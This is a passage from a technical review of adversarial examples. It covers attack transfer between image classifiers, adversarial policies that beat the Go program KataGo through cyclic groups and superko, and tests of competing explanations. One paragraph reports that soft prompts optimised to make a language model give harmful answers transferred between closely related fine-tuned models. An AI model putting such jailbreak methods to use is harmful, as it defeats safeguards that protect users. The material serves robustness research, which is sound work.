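If the VGG-16 chose among the nine wrong classes at random, about 11% of its mistakes would match. The actual figure was 63% in the first attack and 80% in the second. An attack on two networks has to use patterns that both respond to, so the feature account predicts this increase.

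On STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, about 20% of one-step targeted attacks caused different mistakes even in networks with the same architecture and starting weights. With larger perturbations, the networks made the same mistake more often, but different mistakes did not become less common. Waseda and colleagues attribute the different mistakes to perturbations that carry patterns of two classes. These cases count as successful transfer in an untargeted rate, although the simplest form of the feature account predicts that the networks will give the same wrong answer.

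A large perturbation can also cause errors by degrading the image. To limit this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared two limits on perturbation size and required the second model to give the attacker's chosen answer. They created attack images against an ordinary ResNet-50, using ImageNet-style photographs, and tested them on three networks with other designs. OPS is an attack that transforms the image repeatedly to improve transfer.

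| Attack | Any wrong answer, 16/255 | Any wrong answer, 4/255 | Chosen wrong answer, 16/255 | Chosen wrong answer, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

These networks would seem to share most of their weaknesses judging by the 71.9%, but far fewer judging by the 11.7% at the same budget. The zeros for PGD also contrast with Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 experiment, in which about half of ordinary PGD examples transferred with the same wrong label. However, ImageNet has a thousand classes instead of ten, and the networks here differed in design. Even when networks share features, a simple attack evidently may not find them.

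Attacks tend to transfer better between models with similar designs. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet networks and reports untargeted transfer close to 100% between ResNets of different depths, and likewise among VGGs and among DenseNets. Transfer to other families was often much worse, and it sometimes depended on the direction. Attacks made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. Similarity is the same in both directions, so something about the source model must matter too.

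### Learning from an attack and being fooled by it

If attacks transfer because networks share features, a network that can learn from another network's adversarial examples should also be easy to fool with them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the deterministic relabelled set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They then attacked normally trained networks of the same architectures with adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. The architectures that reached higher accuracy after training on the relabelled set were also fooled more often.

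Engstrom and colleagues later added Nakkiran's non-transferring examples to the plot and found that they fitted the trend. This is weak support, because Nakkiran built the examples not to transfer and the attack may also have strengthened the original class.

The original five points are better evidence, but other accounts could explain them as well as the feature account does. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might arrange its features similarly or learn similar linear weights. Either similarity would help it learn from the ResNet-50's adversarial examples and also make it more vulnerable to them.

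### Slightly robust source models

Adversarial training with a very small budget makes a network a much better source of attacks on other networks. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) describes attacks made on ResNet-50 networks whose only difference was their adversarial training budget, measured in ℓ2. Each attack aimed for a chosen wrong class and had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of images that another network then assigned to that class. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP learned to match images with text instead of predicting ImageNet classes.

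| Network tested | Ordinary source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1 is tiny, less than a tenth of one brightness step per value when spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture. Transfer rates depend on the attack as well as on the two models. Even with the ordinary source model, attacks transferred far better here than the plain PGD attacks of Wang and colleagues, because they ran for 300 steps with momentum, random image transformations and a loss suited to targeted attacks.

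Springer and colleagues think that ordinary networks share only a few very vulnerable features, that slightly robust networks learn features that overlap with those of every network they tested, and that very robust networks begin to stop using some features that ordinary networks use. To test this, they altered one image until the source network represented it like a second, unrelated image, then checked whether another network also represented the two more similarly. With a ResNet-50V2 as the other network, the average cosine similarity was 0.284 for an ordinary source, 0.510 for a source trained at 0.5 and 0.321 for one trained at 5. Attack success followed a similar pattern.

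An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), proposes a reason for the overlap. Many non-robust features may respond to small pieces of patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Springer and colleagues trained networks on deterministic relabelled sets, where only non-robust features indicate the right class, and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only a robust network's features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. They scored 22–24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, but only 11–14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. The rebuilt images may still contain some non-robust features, so the CIFAR-10 result in particular is weak evidence.

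*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak by the source model's smoothness and gradient directions, without starting from features. As the perturbation budget used in training grows, the source's loss becomes smoother, which makes its gradient more reliable for building attacks. But its gradients also become less similar in direction to those of ordinary networks. The first change helps transfer and the second hurts it, so transfer rises and then falls.

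They support this account with a lower bound on the chance of transfer that contains the term √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients on any image. Even if both models are perfectly accurate and the attack always fools the source, the bound exceeds zero at an ℓ2 budget of 1 only when S is above 0.5. The bound explains why the two factors matter, but it cannot predict the measured transfer rates.

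Their experiments are more persuasive. Networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which involves no adversarial images, were also better sources for transfer attacks. Crawford and colleagues had found that this method reduces the number of low-scoring examples without making shared features more robust. Slight robustness may therefore help partly because the source network has fewer quirks to exploit, so attacks would have to use patterns that other networks also rely on.

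Highly robust networks share weaknesses mainly with each other. Using perturbations of up to 4/255, Wang and colleagues found that PGD attacks transferred between adversarially trained networks of different designs on 5.8% of images. Direct attacks on these networks succeeded on only 14–42% of images, so transfer was nearly a fifth as successful as a direct attack. Between ordinary networks, which direct attacks almost always fool, the transfer rate was 2.8%. Between an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, it was 0.4% in one direction and 5.6% in the other, even though the two have the same architecture. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes transfer between robust networks to their reliance on the same meaningful regions of an image.

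### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

An attacker with access to a network's internals can perturb its activations instead of its input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that such attacks usually fail to transfer even between networks that compute exactly the same function.

Suppose one network represents an input as two numbers, (a, b), and outputs a. A second network stores them in the opposite order, (b, a), and outputs the second number, which is also a. Any change to the input therefore affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker subtracts 3 from the first internal number in each network, the first network's output falls by 3 and the second's does not change.

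In general, suppose the first network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation and w its output weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. The matrices cancel, so the second network also computes w · φ(x). But if an attacker adds the same δ to each representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. The same argument applies to kernel regression, whose predictions depend only on dot products between representations. A rotation leaves those dot products unchanged, so the data cannot determine which rotated version is right.

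When Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network is equally likely to help or harm the second. The size of its effect on the second network averages about √(2/(πH)) times the size of its effect on the first. For a representation with 512 dimensions, that is 3.5%.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class, and applied it either to the pixels or to the activations of one layer. The pixel attacks worked about as well on new networks as on the networks used to find them, or slightly less well. The activation attacks mostly failed on new networks, though they worked on the networks used to find them. There were some exceptions at the first layer, where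 the representations have probably diverged least. Attacking up to seven networks at once made no clear difference.

The pixel result is less informative because the attacks were allowed such large changes. Their ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about eight times the usual 8/255, and the largest lets an attacker replace the whole image. Some of the pixel attacks may therefore have transferred because they drew something resembling the target class into the image. The mathematical argument does not depend on the budget.

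Attacks on a model's internal representations can transfer to another model when the two models' representations are closely aligned. Gupta and colleagues made 13 closely related language models by fine-tuning a single model on different data. They then optimised a "soft prompt", internal vectors placed before the text, to make one of the models give harmful answers. The soft prompt often worked on the other models too, and the cosine similarity between the models' representations was above 0.9. The similarity between independently developed models was below 0.05, and soft prompts almost always failed to transfer between them. Another similarity measure, CKA, is unaffected by rotations and was as high as 0.99 for some of these pairs, so a high CKA does not guarantee that an attack on representations will transfer.

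A measure that ignores rotations suits input attacks better. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes one for language models, which checks whether two models place the same prompts close together. The superposition account also fits Gupta and colleagues' result, because its predictions about input attacks depend on the overlaps between feature directions, and rotation preserves those overlaps. An input attack that transfers between two networks therefore cannot show that they have the same internal directions.

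### Transfer as a test of the explanations

Transfer provides its clearest evidence about whether memorised wrong labels cause vulnerability. Szegedy and colleagues, as cited by Waseda and colleagues, found that attacks transfer between networks trained on separate sets of images. Those networks shared no mislabelled images, so regions memorised around particular wrong labels cannot easily explain why the same perturbation fools both.

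When an attack transfers, models choose the same wrong class at a rate well above chance, which also counts against explaining transfer by quirks of individual models or by general damage to the picture. Shared data features, superposition and near-linear behaviour all predict this result, so it does not distinguish between them. Similar models share more attacks, but that does not distinguish between these explanations either, particularly as the kind of similarity that matters can vary with the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that a shared architecture mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another.

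Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. Tramèr and colleagues added a small pattern to MNIST digits so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic one can, since the product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly. Before the change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, an attacker could fool the quadratic model by reversing the product's sign. This attack did not transfer to the linear model, even though it reversed a real and perfectly predictive pattern in the data.

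Defining adversarial bugs by their failure to transfer would classify this attack as a bug. It would also make it circular to cite that failure as evidence that transfer depends on features. Crawford and colleagues' ensemble score has the same weakness.

Relabelling is a more independent check, but its result can depend on the network that does the learning. Waseda and colleagues also ran their experiment with perturbations designed to push a ResNet-18 toward one class and a VGG-16 toward another. When trained with the VGG-16's target classes as labels, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0% accuracy on ordinary test images, while a new ResNet-18 reached 10.2%, no better than guessing. Unless the ResNet-18's training run failed, a researcher who had used only that architecture would have wrongly concluded that the perturbations carried no class information. The relabelling experiments on supposed bugs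 should therefore use several architectures.

The training method can matter as much as the architecture. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features carry over poorly from supervised training to methods that need no labels, so transfer between two ordinary classifiers may reflect their shared training method as well as their shared data. CLIP is a harder test of transfer because it was trained so differently from an ordinary classifier. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never caused CLIP to give the attacker's chosen wrong answer, while those made on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 1 did so about a quarter of the time.

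## Exploits of game-playing and reinforcement learning agents

An agent makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets later, whereas the classifiers described so far give one answer to one input. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward.

One way to attack an agent is to alter what it observes, as Huang and colleagues did in 2017. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) notes that most earlier attacks on such agents worked this way. If the agent chooses actions from an image, this is an ordinary image attack that changes the action instead of a class label, so the same explanations should apply.

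Another way to attack an agent is to play against it. Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained adversarial policies, strategies meant to beat one particular opponent, in simulated contests between humanoid robots. The attacker can only make moves that the rules allow and cannot alter the victim's observations directly. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the robots were worse than people at their tasks. Their weakness might therefore have been a simple lack of skill. Go is a better test because Go programs are far stronger than most people.

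### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

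KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. KataGo then improves on these guesses by searching possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

Lan and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo in a way that falls between the two kinds. Wang and colleagues report that Lan's group added two stones to a position, which made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits but hardly changed the winning chances it estimated with 800. As in an image attack, the attacker edits the input slightly and the right answer should stay the same. Here the edit is a pair of moves rather than faint noise, and the deeper search is used in place of a human labeller to check that the answer hasn't changed.

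Wang and colleagues object that the edited position is unrealistic, because its move history implies that KataGo chose a poor move. An attacker who could force such a move could instead make KataGo resign. The deeper search is also an imperfect check, since it may share the weakness being tested.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial network by having it play KataGo thousands of times. KataGo stayed fixed, and the adversary learned only from its own moves so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. An ordinary Go program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the adversary predicted them by querying KataGo's network, without access to its weights.

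The adversary began with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

The first weakness the adversary found was that KataGo passed too early. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained on, every stone left on the board counts as alive. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger territory, which cancelled KataGo's points there. KataGo could have captured these stones but passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move.

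Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, using 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a different weakness.

### Groups that form a loop

The second adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a large ring, called a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring. KataGo usually predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

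David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information mainly between neighbouring points. Wu suspects it learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, because every path ends. In a ring, the totals can keep going round, and the network counts the same liberties again.

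Suppose a ring has five liberties and the stones around it have eight, so the ring will lose a race to capture. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets ten and predicts that the ring will win, so it does not defend it.

Wu's main evidence is that editing the position to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the inner group remains surrounded. It also makes no difference whether the liberties are inside or outside the ring. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so training did little to favour a harder method that handles them. Wu was more than 70% confident in this account as a general description.

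Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differ by one stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activations were similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. A version of KataGo trained on cyclic positions differed from the original in a similar pattern. These results suggest where the network responds to rings, but don't show that those channels count liberties.

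### More search, human players and other programs

The table gives the cyclic adversary's win rate when KataGo used different amounts of search. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when its search uses 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search clearly helps. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But an adversary trained against deeper search set traps that took longer to unfold. In five positions from games this adversary won against KataGo at a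 million visits, KataGo did not find the right move even with a billion.

The adversary loses to amateurs at Go but beats KataGo by exploiting a specific mistake, and people can learn to do the same. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. With no computer help, Pelrine beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits.

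The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, so these figures probably understate how much the programs share the weakness. Wu found that both programs also badly misevaluated cyclic positions. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

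Some weaknesses were specific to one stage of training. An adversary that had learned to beat an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones, and the adversary that beat the latest version did poorly against the early one.

### Three defences and their new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer version that used only 32 visits. After further training against such versions, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

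Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the third, the researchers replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Type of new attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
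|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
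| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none held against every new adversary. The separately trained adversary won almost no games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97% of games at the same number of visits. More search also weakened the cyclic attack on the December 2023 version. The attack's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

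The separately trained adversary is the most informative case because it learned to use rings even though Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use them. During the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had met, and the next adversary then found another kind of ring. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender.

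The gift attack exploits a separate weakness involving the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary leads KataGo to give up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the board*, Wu reports that changing the superko rule does not change the network's predictions in these positions. The same shape is common in real games where the rule makes no difference, so the network has probably learned that giving up the stones is harmless. The mistake shows within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes about rings.

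### Architecture, self-play or missing examples

The vision transformer's losses rule out convolution as a necessary cause, but Wu's double counting remains possible, since a transformer could also learn to pass totals from point to point. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likeliest remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never learn about a weakness they share. If neither copy notices that a ring can be captured, neither tries to capture it, and the result of the game seems to confirm that the ring was safe.

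The vulnerability probably doesn't require self-play either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. They played each against the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network still misjudged rings and lost 70.4% of games, while one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 23.9%. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples is the only proposed cause present in all these cases.

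The mixed network solves less of the problem than the drop in losses suggests. Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict which player would own the stones in the rings, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Always predicting 0, or "undecided", would give an error of 1. The mixed network was therefore no longer confidently wrong on average, but it had not learned to judge rings reliably. No one trained a new adversary against it, although new adversaries defeated every defence of Tseng and colleagues.

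Wu is more cautious about the mechanism in a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, saying that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. Wu also gives another example of a rule of thumb that fails on rings. An eye is usually false, meaning that it won't keep a group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but Wu considers the general problem unsolved because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways.

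KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes the new networks as significantly stronger with the same amount of search. Greater strength did not protect earlier versions, and switching to transformers did not protect Tseng and colleagues' program, so finding out whether the weakness is gone would require training a new adversary.

### Comparison with attacks on images

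For almost every photograph, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can make an ordinary image network give a wrong answer. The Go adversary may need more than a hundred moves to reach a position that KataGo misjudges, and most natural positions are far from any such position. Once a large ring is almost complete, a single stone can close it and turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. If that stone doesn't change whether the group truly lives or dies, this is a sensitivity-based example that changes one point in 361. The linear explanation doesn't fit it well, because a Go player cannot change every point by a tiny amount.

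Pelrine learned the Go attack as a short recipe that a person can follow, whereas nobody could work out by eye which way to shift each of an image's 3,072 colour values. The most similar image attacks are those people can make by hand, such as rotating a photograph or redrawing part of a digit. The recipe also works in many different Go games and against several programs, so it is unlikely to exploit an adversarial bug in one network.

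The training data can explain why attacks transfer between Go programs. If a rule works in more than 99.9% of games, separately trained programs can all learn it and then fail in the same rare positions. This resembles the explanation that attacks transfer between image classifiers because the classifiers learn the same features. But non-robust features can be made to fail on ordinary images, whereas the Go rule fails only in unusual positions. The rule is closer to the overly robust features described by Tramèr and colleagues, which predict the label in a dataset but not in the wider task.

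The failure of adversarial training to generalise in both image classification and Go is weak evidence of a shared cause. PGD needs so little computing power that image networks can train against a new attack on every batch, and they do gain lasting resistance to new attacks within the same norm and budget. In the nine-round defence of Tseng and colleagues, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so KataGo trained against only a handful of adversaries. This is more like training an image network on a fixed collection of attacked images. The small number of adversaries in training may partly explain why KataGo failed against new ones.

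Other similarities arise simply from worst-case search, which finds the mistake that is easiest to trigger, even if the model rarely makes it in normal use. A single attack method of this kind found the Go program KataGo's mistakes about passing, rings of stones and superko, but each needed a different repair. The success of one method against many systems therefore doesn't show that their vulnerabilities share a cause.

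The strongest argument that the Go weakness and image attacks share a cause is that both can involve situations that were rare in training, but this applies only to some image attacks. Stutz and colleagues found that more training data reduced errors on realistic adversarial images but barely affected vulnerability to faint noise under ordinary training. Cyclic positions in Go are also realistic, since legal play produces them, and adding examples of them to the training data corrected most of the known mistakes. The Go weakness therefore probably resembles a classifier's errors on unusual but natural images more than its errors under pixel changes of up to 8/255.

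One way to test this would be to make rings common from the start of training. A participant in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* suggested toroidal Go, in which opposite edges of the board are joined and rings occur more often. If rarity is the main cause, a new adversary trained against a program that had learned this way should need to find another weakness. If the adversary still won with rings, the cause would more likely be a limit on what these networks can easily learn.

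## How well each explanation has predicted new results

Researchers have rarely tested the explanations for image attacks in a way that could count against them, as the test suggested for toroidal Go could. They proposed most of these explanations after they knew the main facts.

### Facts explained afterwards

Gorton and Lewis list six known facts and explain each of them by superposition:

- attacks succeed on essentially all neural networks;
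- the perturbations look like unstructured noise;
- attacks transfer between separately trained networks;
- adversarial training is costly and lowers ordinary accuracy;
- adversarially trained networks are easier for people to interpret;
- networks trained on relabelled adversarial images classify ordinary images well.

They explain the noisy look, for example, by saying that an attacker changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. All six explanations could be right, but they are weak evidence because other accounts explain many of the same observations. Non-robust features also explain transfer and the relabelling result, and the linear account explains why attacks exist and transfer.

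Superposition could also have explained results other than those observed. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, between 5% and 98% of attacks transferred, depending on how features were arranged in the networks. Almost any transfer rate between real networks would have fit superposition, unless someone had measured the arrangements first.

Gorton and Lewis also successfully predicted that sparse autoencoders would reconstruct the activations of robust networks more accurately. They argue in a footnote that a hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later thinks of another explanation. That is reasonable, but their prediction was about reconstruction error. When Bereska and colleagues counted features instead, they found that adversarial training often increased the number.

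Papers rarely record whether a prediction came before the experiment, so here a prediction counts as made in advance if the explanation implies the result without being adjusted to fit it.

### Less linear models

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. If so, less linear models should be more robust, and training that makes a network robust should also make it less linear.

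Adversarial training instead appears to make a network's loss closer to linear near the data. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the loss becomes smoother as the adversarial training budget grows, and the gradient of a smoother loss changes less from point to point. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also reports a strong association between robustness and linearity.

The same paper tests another consequence of the linear account. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The linear account suggests that an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. In the tests, they usually lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear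 account. That conclusion is too strong, because Goodfellow and colleagues' account requires only approximate linearity, and a path can cross many boundaries between regions while the network's slope hardly changes.

The prediction about safety fails because a linear function can be steep or shallow. Suppose two networks both score "cat" 4 points above "dog". In one, the lead falls by 2 points for every 1/255 of perturbation, and in the other by 0.25. The first network fails at 2/255 and the second at 16/255, although both are perfectly linear. Adversarial training can make a network both more linear and less steep.

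Comparisons between kinds of model also gave mixed results. Radial kernel machines are less linear than ordinary networks and often harder to fool, but boosted trees are highly non-linear and very easy to fool.

### More training data

If a shortage of data causes vulnerability, more data should narrow the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. The gap has narrowed with adversarial training. RobustBench tracks progress by testing every model with AutoAttack, and it also accepts attacks designed for a particular defence. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A dash means the sources used here give no figure.

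| Network | No attack | Under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, trained with extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% | 30.2 points |
| Published in 2023 | – | 70.7% | – |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | – | 73.7% | – |
| Highest in the ranking, July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 18.3 points |

The 2019 figures come from an older copy of the ranking, found in *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. The 2023 figure comes from *Auto-ART*. The highest result comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. None of these models dates from after 2024, so the ranking may lag behind current research.

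More data cannot explain all of the improvement, because the networks also grew, from 28 layers in the 2019 network to 94 in the highest-ranked one. But the older ranking also includes an 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images, which reached 58.5%, almost as much as the 2019 network, so more data can evidently make up for some lack of size. The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as both data and network size grow.

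Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary models on unattacked images, even when trained on more data. The highest-ranked robust model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Bunzel also compared 41 robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust models were 7.9 points less accurate on average.

Even practically unlimited data does not make a network robust without adversarial training. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks on an artificial image task for which they could approximate infinite data. The remaining test errors lay close to the true boundary between classes and looked difficult to people. But adversarial examples existed almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to realistic images reduced these errors by 90%.

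Stutz and colleagues found the same division. The prediction therefore holds for realistic attacks and for networks trained on attacked images, but not for ordinarily trained networks facing pixel noise.

A broader study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), tested 36 vision models on images with coloured geometric masks, blur, artistic styles and other visible changes. Models trained on more data did slightly better. The attacks' success rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data, and the fitted line drops from about 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the trend may not be due to data alone.

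### Errors under random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) derived a numerical prediction from the view that adversarial examples follow from errors under random noise.

Suppose someone makes many noisy copies of a photograph by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Let μ be the share of these copies that the network misclassifies. If the decision boundary near the photograph is flat, the nearest error lies at an ℓ2 distance of

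d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. The formula works because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary affects whether the input crosses it. That part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, and it exceeds d with probability μ.

For example, if a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, the nearest error should be −0.1 · Φ⁻¹(0.01), or about 0.23, from the original image. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 · √3072, or about 5.5, away. The 1% error rate therefore implies an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy.

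The formula has no adjustable parameters, so it could easily have failed. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, used it to predict the distance to the nearest error, and compared that with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. The measured distances were close to the predictions for ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and for networks trained on noisy images. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the errors were farther away than predicted.

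Individual images can still be far from the average pattern. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The formula would predict that distance only if the network labelled about 38% of the noisy copies "indri".

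Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices through image space. Errors found with random noise and with PGD lay in the same connected region, and its edge looked nearly straight. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' original guess that adversarial examples sit in scattered pockets. It is compatible with the many linear regions found along attack paths, since a boundary made of many small pieces can look flat at a larger scale.

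For noisy photographs, a theorem gives a similar limit without assuming a flat boundary. For any model, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the model's error rate on noisy copies. At σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 would require an error rate of no more than about three in ten million. Five networks came close to this limit, so their boundaries were almost as far from noisy images as their error rates allowed.

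The noise account also predicts that a defence against attacks should help against noise, and vice versa. Adversarial training and training on noisy images each improved both kinds of robustness. Several defences that only hid the gradient from attackers did not help against noise, as expected if they had not moved the errors farther from the images. One exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network, which became more resistant to small perturbations but not to noise. Its boundary does not fit the flat model, perhaps because its first layer ignores small pixel values.

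The connection does not hold for every kind of damaged image. On photographs with severely reduced contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 55.3%, while an ordinary one scored 85.7%.

Ford and colleagues made the most precise successful prediction of the four, but their account does not explain why networks make errors under noise. Non-robust features, superposition or a tilted boundary could each cause those errors.

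### A dataset without non-robust features

If networks are vulnerable because they learn non-robust features, removing those features from the training data should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by building a "robust dataset" in four steps:

1. Take an adversarially trained network and record its last-layer activations for a training image, say of a frog.
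2. Start from another training image, chosen without regard to its label.
3. Change that image gradually until its activations match those of the frog image.
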